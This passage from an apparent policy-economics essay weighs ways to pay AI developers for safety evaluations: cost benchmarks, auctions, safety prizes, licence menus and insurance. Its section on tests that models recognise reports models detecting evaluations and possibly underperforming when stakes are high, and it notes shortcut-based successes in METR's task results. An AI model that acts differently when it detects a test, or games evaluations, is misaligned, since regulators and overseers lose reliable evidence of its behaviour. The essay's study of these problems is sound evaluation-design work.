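The other failure can happen even if no developer leaves. Suppose C spends 20 on making its model better at using software tools and reports it as safety spending. Its reported cost rises from 70 to 90. Its norm is still D's cost of 90, so its payment rises from 80 to 90. Because C is B's comparator, B's norm also rises from 70 to 90, and B receives 10 more. The regulator now pays 360 for the safety work it used to get for 340. An audit of B would find nothing wrong, and C would appear to meet its norm exactly.

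D would gain even more from the same trick, because it would get back the whole 20.

Honest developers will also have trouble drawing the line. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains how much a test result depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks with a harness that condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of it. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, the coding agent it offers customers. An engineer who improves Codex therefore improves both a product and a test instrument.

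The regulator could count only avoidable costs, meaning what the developer would save if it stopped the safety work but kept selling the model. C would have built better tools for its customers anyway, so none of the 20 would count. A simulated power station that C built only to see whether its model could attack one would count in full. For cases between these two, auditors would have to guess what a developer would have done without the tests. The regulator could reduce the guesswork by setting rules for common cases before the year starts, such as never counting a harness that is also used in a product. Developers would then bear some real safety costs themselves, and the regulator might have to pay for a shared test harness that nobody sells.

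Fines would have to be large to deter C. If auditors have a one-in-four chance of catching the false entry, and C must repay the 10 if caught, it still expects to keep 7.5. A fine of 30 would only offset that expected gain. Deterring D would take a fine of more than 60.

### What counts as a completed evaluation

The example ignores that two developers can run the same test questions with very different computing budgets. OpenAI's playbook cites a hacking evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, 500 attempts would cost $50,000 with the smaller budget and $500,000 with the larger one. If the regulator's definition of a suite didn't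 specify the budget, the developer that chose the smaller one would set the norm for the others.

Running the whole test isn't enough either. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. People then reviewed the apparent successes and found that some relied on shortcuts. Excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Checking for shortcuts takes staff time, so a developer that skipped it would look more efficient.

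Existing standards cover much of what the regulator would need. The UK AI Security Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires evidence that a person or a frontier model can complete at least one sample of the test, and asks evaluators to read the logs for technical faults that could make a model underperform. It also requires tests of any custom tools or scoring programs. OpenAI wants each report to identify the claim under test, the exact system, the budget and the checks for cheating. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns about developers that publish results only for models with their safeguards switched on, since these models look less dangerous than they would be if someone got past the safeguards.

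The regulator could combine these requirements into a checklist and count only the suites that pass. The regulator would also have to guarantee evaluators enough time for testing. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

A checklist is practical mainly for standard tests. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) does not cover red-teaming or tests of AI agents. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. Even for automated tests with fixed questions, consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", NIST, the American standards agency, writes in its request for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

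The regulator could avoid many disputes by running the standard suites itself. In July, NIST (2026) described a new voluntary programme that tests models in a closed environment, on data that developers haven't seen, with common scoring. If the regulator did the same, every model would be tested the same way, and a developer's only costs would be for supplying the model and answering questions.

### Tests that the model recognises

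An evaluation suite can meet every item on the checklist and still reveal little if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked them to tell the two apart. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big developers scored higher than its predecessors.

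Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an outside evaluation affected by this problem. Apollo Research received early versions of the model on 24 and 26 January 2026 and found no severe misbehaviour. But the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo thought the results were weak evidence. Apollo expected better experiments to take a long time to design, and it gave no formal assessment. The five-developer scheme would count this as zero completed suites, but it would have counted one if the evaluator had ignored the problem. The regulator should therefore pay for a documented inconclusive result.

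How often a model mentions being tested is an unreliable guide to how well it can detect a test. The UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 4.6 for three working days and found that the model mentioned evaluation in 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with 11 per cent for Opus 4.5. Yet when the institute showed each model two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, Opus 4.6 was right 80 per cent of the time and Opus 4.5 was right 72 per cent of the time.

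Models that recognise a test don't always behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a difference of more than 1 per cent in compliance depending on whether they thought they were observed. It also cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites further work suggesting that models' ability to recognise a test varies independently of their tendency to act on it. These findings make recognisable tests less worrying, though such studies could miss a model that underperforms only when the stakes are high.

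The best available remedy is to measure how easily models recognise each suite and to report the figure with the results. The method used by Li and colleagues works on any test written for Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework, and needs no access to a model's internals. The regulator could then replace the suites that models recognise most easily. More realistic suites will probably cost more, so the regulator shouldn't compare the costs of developers running different versions.

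The regulator shouldn't tie money to small differences in the score. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions can understate a model's ability by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between their best and worst models. The rankings also depended on the mix of models that produced the real-use records.

### The price of a developer's own computing

Common accounts would value computing at the same price whether a developer owns its chips or rents them, which can make waste profitable. Suppose the regulator values an hour on a chip at $4, and a developer spends $1.50 to run a chip it already owns for another hour. With a benchmark share of 0.5, each unnecessary hour adds $2 to the payment and $1.50 to the developer's real costs, so the developer gains 50 cents.

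In general, this happens whenever

(1 − b)p > m

where p is the common price, b is the benchmark share and m is what another hour really costs the developer. A higher benchmark share would help, but the regulator may have good reasons to keep it at 0.5.

Taking computing out of the norm would be simpler. Each standard suite would come with a set amount of computing, and the regulator would pay a published price for that amount and nothing beyond it. The norm would then cover only staff time and outside fees. OpenAI already recommends that evaluation reports include the number of tokens, attempts and hours, so developers could supply the quantities.

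Tokens aren't a perfect unit, because a large model needs more computing to produce one than a small model does. The regulator would have to set a price per token for each model, using figures from the developer it is paying. Auditors could check those figures against the developer's internal records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing, though to assess safety rather than costs. If a developer runs tests on chips rented from an independent supplier, an invoice would be enough.

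### Suites that change every year

Since tests can change within months, the regulator would compare costs from the same year, whereas Norway uses two-year-old accounts. Even yearly comparisons may be too infrequent. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as a developer changes its model or the software around it. They want findings to state the conditions under which they apply and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

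The regulator could number each version of a suite and compare only developers that ran the same one. When it introduces a new version, it could choose two developers by lot to run both. If the new version costs them 1.5 times as much as the old, the regulator could multiply older norms by 1.5 until it has better data. METR did something similar in January 2026. After enlarging its set of tasks and moving to different software, it retested models under the new setup so that the results would be comparable. Two developers are a weak basis for a conversion factor. Both would also gain by exaggerating the cost of the new version, so the auditors would have to watch those runs closely.

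Targets set in advance can also turn out to be impossible. Spanish universities receive part of their public funding for meeting goals agreed with regional governments, and in some regions the money at stake is 10 per cent of their basic funding. Cook, Ramón and colleagues (2018), in *DEA-based benchmarking for performance evaluation in pay-for-performance incentive plans*, propose checking such goals afterwards against what the best universities achieved. If a goal was out of reach, the payer uses DEA to replace it with one the results show was attainable, keeping payments as close as possible to what the original goals implied.

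In their formula, a university receives the full incentive if it meets the goal. Otherwise it receives

1 − (goal − result)/result

of the incentive, and nothing if the goal was at least twice the result. An AI regulator could use the same formula for a bonus. Suppose it asks a developer for 16 suites of a new test, but the test proves harder than expected and the developer completes 10. It gets 40 per cent of the bonus. If the best comparable developer managed only 12, the regulator can change the goal to 12 and pay 80 per cent. The developers would know this in advance, however, and if they all worked slowly the goal would come down for everyone.

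### Keeping costs from rivals

Rivals could infer from a developer's spending on evaluations how many specialists it employs, or how expensive its newest model is to run. In the five-developer scheme, the payments reveal such spending even if the norms are kept secret. E knows that it spent 65 and received 60, and that the benchmark share is 0.5, so it can work out that its norm was 2 × 60 − 65 = 55, which is exactly what B spent.

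The regulator could average the two cheapest comparators instead of using the cheapest. E's norm would be the average of B's 55 and C's 70, or 62.5, and E couldn't tell what either had spent. This would cost the regulator another 12.5 a year, because A, B and E would all get higher norms. It also wouldn't hide D's spending from C, because D is C's only comparator.

A developer that appeals against its norm needs more detail than a single average. For safety audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Independent experts acting for E could inspect B's accounts in the same way and report only whether B's work was comparable. Evaluators' secrets need protection too, because a detailed bill for a test could reveal what it contains. *Ensuring mutual privacy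 is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders can't fully trust an evaluation if evaluators lack privacy from the developer.

Competition law limits how developers may share the figures. Agri Stats, an American company, collected prices, output and costs from chicken, turkey and pork producers and sent them reports comparing their results. The federal government and several states settled a lawsuit against it on 7 May, just before the trial (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison resolves antitrust lawsuit with Agri Stats*, 2026). The states said the reports had let meat companies collude on prices. The law firm WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) says the proposed settlement ends reports on individual competitors' prices but allows more aggregated price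 reports. Reports on costs and output may continue if they use older data.

Five developers that pooled their costs through an industry body would have trouble meeting those conditions. An average of two companies' costs is barely an aggregate, and old figures are of little use when the tests keep changing. The developers would also lack official guidance on collaboration between competitors, which the Justice Department says companies have not had since earlier guidelines were withdrawn in 2024. On 23 February 2026, the department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on possible new guidance, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), and their questions cover sharing information and data.

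Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may keep developers from working together on safety, even where the work would be lawful. He lists price fixing and the exchange of competitively sensitive information among the concerns. Sharing technical findings is probably less risky than sharing cost data. The law firm Pillsbury notes that American agencies have said exchanging technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to cause antitrust problems.

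The safest arrangement is for a regulator with legal powers to collect the accounts, so that developers never exchange them. The regulator would tell each developer only its own norm and publish industry totals after a delay. A voluntary scheme, such as one under the White House accord, would lack these powers and would need the antitrust agencies' approval before anyone shared figures.

### Which costs are ready for a benchmark

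Standard test runs are the best candidates for benchmarking. A regulator can specify the questions, the computing budget and the scoring, and have someone else repeat a sample of the runs. It then mostly has to compare the staff time that developers need to set up a run and review its logs. Even five developers could provide a useful norm for that time, as long as they all run the same version of the test.

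Audit hours are also suitable, and the regulator may find more auditors to compare than there are developers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, which differ in how much auditors see and how far they rely on the company's own statements. The regulator could compare the hours that different auditors spend on the same procedure at the same level, such as reading 200 test logs or checking who has access to a model's weights. This would work only for the two lower levels, because the two higher levels aren't yet feasible. Comparing whole audits would be riskier, since a large developer takes longer to audit than a small one.

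A benchmark for monitoring costs would have to wait, because a count of monitoring hours includes hours from monitors that catch nothing. The regulator could plant harmless incidents and count only the hours from monitors that catch most of them. Until it has tried that, it should reimburse monitoring at cost.

Red-teaming and tests of AI agents in complicated settings are less ready for a cost benchmark. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from testing a model to testing a system of several agents adds sources of variation to the results. If two competent teams can reach different results with the same effort, one team's lower cost is weak evidence that the other wasted money.

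Open-ended safety research shouldn't have a cost norm, because the developer that spends the least may have given up first. Such research can also overlap with routine testing, as Apollo found with Claude Opus 4.6. When it does, a regulator could pay the standard rate for the routine test and reimburse the new experiments at cost, up to a budget that independent researchers had approved.

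## Auctions, insurance and market rules that need no cost benchmark

A cost norm is reliable only if the accounts behind it are, and auditors may struggle to separate a developer's safety work from its product work. Researchers have proposed ways to price safety without inspecting those accounts. The price comes from bids, test results, customers or insurance premiums.

### Buying evaluations at auction

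Bogetoft and Nielsen (2003), in *Yardstick Based Procurement Design In Natural Resource Management*, designed an auction for a government that wants to buy one project, such as a national park, from bidders who offer different things. Each bidder states what it would deliver and what that would cost. The government gives each bid a score:

score = V(y) − (1 + k)x

Here V(y) is what the output y is worth to the public, x is the stated cost, and k is the extra cost of raising a dollar in tax. The bidder with the highest score wins, and the government pays it the DEA cost norm for its output. The government calculates this norm from the other bids, so it needs no records of past spending.

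Suppose a regulator wants to hire one third-party evaluator, and k is zero:

| Evaluator | Suites offered | Stated cost | Value to the regulator | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 80 | 195 | 115 |
| Q | 10 | 110 | 240 | 130 |
| S | 12 | 160 | 260 | 100 |

Q wins, and the regulator pays it 120 because a combination of half of P and half of S would deliver 10 suites for that amount. Q keeps 10 of that. In the better-known second-score auction, the regulator pays the winner just enough to bring its score down to the runner-up's, here 240 − 115 = 125. The DEA version saves 5, but it would cost 5 more than the second-score auction if the regulator valued P's suites at 205. Bogetoft and Nielsen show that neither auction is always cheaper, though the second-score auction does at least as well if value rises in a straight line with output. The DEA payment is less sensitive to mistakes about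 value, because V is used to help choose the winner but not to set the price.

They argue that bidders do best to state their true costs, because a bid doesn't affect the bidder's own payment. The argument holds for overstating, which only makes a bidder less likely to win, but it seems to have a gap for understating. They say that a bidder who wins by understating would lose money, but they also assume that the norm is never below a bidder's true cost. Suppose the regulator values P's suites at 215, so P leads with a score of 135. If Q states a cost of 100 instead of its true cost of 110, it scores 140, wins, receives 120 and makes a profit of 10. The regulator could fix this by paying the lower of the norm and the second-score payment. Q would then receive 105 and lose 5.

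The auction also needs several bidders. Nobody else offers as many suites as S, so S has no norm unless the regulator assumes that smaller bidders could scale up. Bogetoft and Nielsen leave that problem, and the case of several winners, to future research. A regulator could use such an auction to hire someone to build a shared test harness, but not to buy monitoring that only the developer can do.

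### A prize for the safer model

Developers could also compete on how safe their models are. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme in which the regulator sets a minimum safety score and bars any model below it. The regulator then pairs the remaining models at random and gives the developer of the safer model in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers don't get their safety spending back.

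If there were only a minimum, each developer would spend just enough to reach it. With the premium, a developer's best choice is to spend

p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

where p is the cost of reaching the minimum, v is what the premium is worth to that developer, and F(v) is the share of developers who value it less. Suppose p is 90 and the developers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 20. A developer that values the premium at 20 spends 100, and one that values it at 10 spends 92.5. On average, developers spend 3.3 more than the minimum requires and receive premiums worth 6.7 to them. Half of the premium's value therefore goes into safety, and the developers keep the rest.

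Bornstein and colleagues report that their scheme raises spending on compliance by up to 20 per cent and participation by up to 15 per cent, compared with a minimum standard alone. They calculated these gains from their model, using two assumed distributions of developers' values, and did not test how real companies would respond. They also trained image classifiers to check that spending more improves compliance. When the share of training pictures showing the minority group rose from 5 to 50 per cent, a measure of unequal error rates fell from 22.6 to 9.4. Red-teaming is less predictable than collecting pictures, which has a fairly predictable effect, because another month of red-teaming may find nothing.

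The model also assumes that every developer pays the same for a given level of safety, and that developers differ only in how much they value releasing their AI models and winning the premium. The result therefore applies to an industry without the hidden cost differences that make safety work hard to price.

The regulator needs a single score for each model, but it doesn't need to know what developers spent. Bornstein and colleagues point to the Future of Life Institute's safety index, which averages experts' assessments in several areas. Developers competing for a premium would work on whichever area was cheapest to improve, so the regulator would have to decide how much weight to give biological risk compared with privacy.

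### Licences that only safe developers want

Laffont and Tirole's menu leads firms to reveal their costs by choosing a contract. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, use a menu to make developers reveal whether their models comply with a rule. A developer pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which caps its earnings based on how its model performs on the regulator's tests. The menu should be worthless to developers who know their models break the rule and profitable for all others.

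Suppose the fee is 10, and a licence lets a developer earn 100 if its model passes a test and nothing if it fails. A developer whose unsafe model has a 5 per cent chance of passing expects to earn 5, so it stays out. One whose safe model has a 60 per cent chance expects to earn 60, so it enters. The scheme works as long as an unsafe model's chance of passing is no higher than the fee divided by the maximum earnings, or 10 per cent here. If a frontier developer's release is worth $10 billion and an unsafe model has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the fee must be at least $500 million.

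The main result of Singh and colleagues is that perfect screening is possible only for some rules. Apart from a technical condition, any random mixture of results that break the rule must also break it. Many sensible rules fail this requirement. Suppose a regulator allows harmful answers to at most 10 per cent of biology questions and at most 10 per cent of hacking questions:

| Model | Harmful answers, biology | Harmful answers, hacking | Complies |
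|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 16% | 0% | No |
| Second model | 0% | 16% | No |
| Random mixture of the two | 8% | 8% | Yes |

A developer with two unsafe models could comply by sending each question to one of them at random. The regulator can't redesign the licence to prevent this without also shutting out some honest developers. The mixture's expected earnings are the average of the two models' expected earnings, so if neither model can recover the licence fee, the mixture can't either. But then an honest developer with a single model that scores 8 per cent on both tests can't recover the fee either.

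A checklist of separate limits usually has this problem. The regulator can accept turning away some compliant developers, or it can set a limit on the average instead. An average limit of 7 per cent would exclude all three cases in the table, but it would admit a model that gave harmful answers to 13 per cent of the biology questions and none of the hacking questions. The average limit may be the worse choice if the biology questions are about weapons.

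Singh and colleagues tried the method on models that classify pictures of birds, with a fee of 15 and maximum earnings of 250. A model that relied on the background of the picture couldn't recover the fee, while one trained to rely on it less earned the maximum. The regulator in this experiment had a good description of a non-compliant model's results, which nobody has for a model that might help with a biological attack.

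### What customers will pay for

Some pressure for safety comes from the market without any scheme. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training, which reduces an agency's cost per sale, c, according to

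c = a + h/nˢ

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, n is the amount of useful safety data, h is how much accidents cost when there is little such data, and s is how quickly more data reduces them.

Tsoy finds that the competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents takes customers from its rivals. In the formulas, with two firms and a substitutability of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a cost saving is worth a third more to the firm that makes it than to the industry as a whole. The provider may invest too little, because its safety work benefits every agency but it must bargain with each one over the access fee and gets only part of the gain. More competition among the agencies can also reduce total investment, since it lowers the profits that make safety worth paying for.

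In this model, a legal safety minimum for the provider's model or the agencies' products never reduces total safety investment, and a high enough minimum increases it. If the minimum is too strict, the provider may leave the market. Fines increase investment but reduce profits, while subsidies increase both at public expense. These findings depend on perfect enforcement. They differ from those of Laufer and colleagues, who found in a simpler model that weak safety regulation could backfire.

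Tsoy's main measure of welfare is consumers' benefit from what they buy plus the industry's profits. It leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. By that measure, firms can spend too much on safety. With four firms, this happens when substitutability is above about two thirds. A regulator shouldn't relax its rules on that basis, because preventing the omitted harm is much of the rules' purpose.

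The model also excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency loses customers if its chatbot misleads them, but it loses nothing if the same AI model helps a stranger make a pathogen. Market pressure is therefore weakest for the dangers that frontier evaluations are meant to find. The finding that providers underinvest supports a subsidy, which Tsoy suggests the regulator could partly fund by taxing the companies involved. But a regulator that pays a share of a provider's safety spending still has to audit the provider's accounts to check that spending.

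### Insurers as regulators

The AI Frontiers essay on verifiers proposed compulsory insurance so that an insurer would have money at risk if a developer was unsafe. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when this would reduce harm. Insurance could increase harm, because an insured developer has less to lose from an accident. To reduce harm overall, insurers have to more than offset this effect by inspecting their customers, charging careful ones less and refusing careless ones. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer, though according to the paper the company did not fund the research.

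Nuclear power is an encouraging precedent. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that it reduces catastrophic accidents such as oil spills, but sometimes makes small, frequent pollution worse. Insurers also failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic, and took heavy losses.

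Trout expects little from a law that makes many AI companies buy about $100 million of cover for everyday harms. Insurers would compete on price and wait to learn about the risk from claims, and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout's preferred law would apply only to the few frontier developers and to named catastrophes. It would require a minimum of about $2 billion of cover and ban developers from insuring through their own subsidiaries.

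Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell that much cover. People in the industry told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6 to 10 per cent of the insured amount each year, and Trout expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion. The government would therefore have to push developers into forming a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) or force insurers to share the risk. Trout also favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm whether or not it was careless. If liability depends on carelessness, an insurer can reduce claims by helping with the legal defence, or by keeping the industry's standards low.

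At a premium of 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover costs $200 million a year. If a developer spends $60 million on better testing, and the insurer notices the improvement and lowers the premium to $120 million, the developer gains $20 million. If the insurer can't tell good testing from bad, the premium stays at $200 million and the developer saves $60 million by not improving its testing.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work Trout discusses, argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to price individual companies' AI risk. Trout concedes the difficulty but replies that insurers can demand specific safeguards before they sell cover, and that premiums based on the size of a company's operations would discourage it from deploying models too widely. Both replies are reasonable, but a premium based on size doesn't reward testing, and a regulator could demand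 the same safeguards without an insurer.

The premium also reflects only the harm the insurer would pay for. If a catastrophe costing $100 billion has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payout is $20 million. The developer remains liable for the rest, but can pay only what its assets cover. Trout thinks that raising the insured amount beyond some point would change safety efforts little, but does not estimate that point.

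### Is safety easier to measure than cost?

Each of these approaches replaces some knowledge of costs with knowledge of something else:

| Approach | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|
| Cost benchmark | What each developer spent, and whether it did the work properly |
| Procurement auction | What each offer is worth, and whether the winner delivers it |
| Prize for the safer model | Which of two models is safer |
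| Menu of licences | How often an unsafe model would pass the tests |
| Legal minimum | Whether a model is safe enough |
| Insurance | How likely a catastrophe is, and how much it would cost |

Prizes, licences and insurance premiums depend on how dangerous a model is, whereas a regulator with a cost benchmark can check the quality of an evaluation without judging the danger.

The rate of common failures may be easier to measure than costs. Suppose one model gives harmful answers 1.5 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent. If a regulator asks each model 1,000 questions, the worse one will score better about one time in five. With 10,000 questions each, that will almost never happen. Asking more questions is probably simpler than working out which of a developer's engineers were doing safety work.

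Rare failures are much harder to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails less than once in a million attempts, a regulator needs about three million attempts without a failure. At $100 an attempt, the price implied by the earlier example of a small computing budget, the test would cost $300 million. Even then, the result would hold only if the attempts resembled what real attackers do and the model didn't behave differently because it recognised the test. Insurers have no better data, since there have been no AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

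Paying for results also gives developers a reason not to find problems, since they could lose a prize, a licence or a lower premium if they did. The regulator therefore couldn't rely on developers' own tests and would have to hire independent evaluators and decide what to pay them. An auction could set the fees for standard tests that several evaluators can run. Where only one or two can do the work, the regulator would again have to estimate what it should cost.
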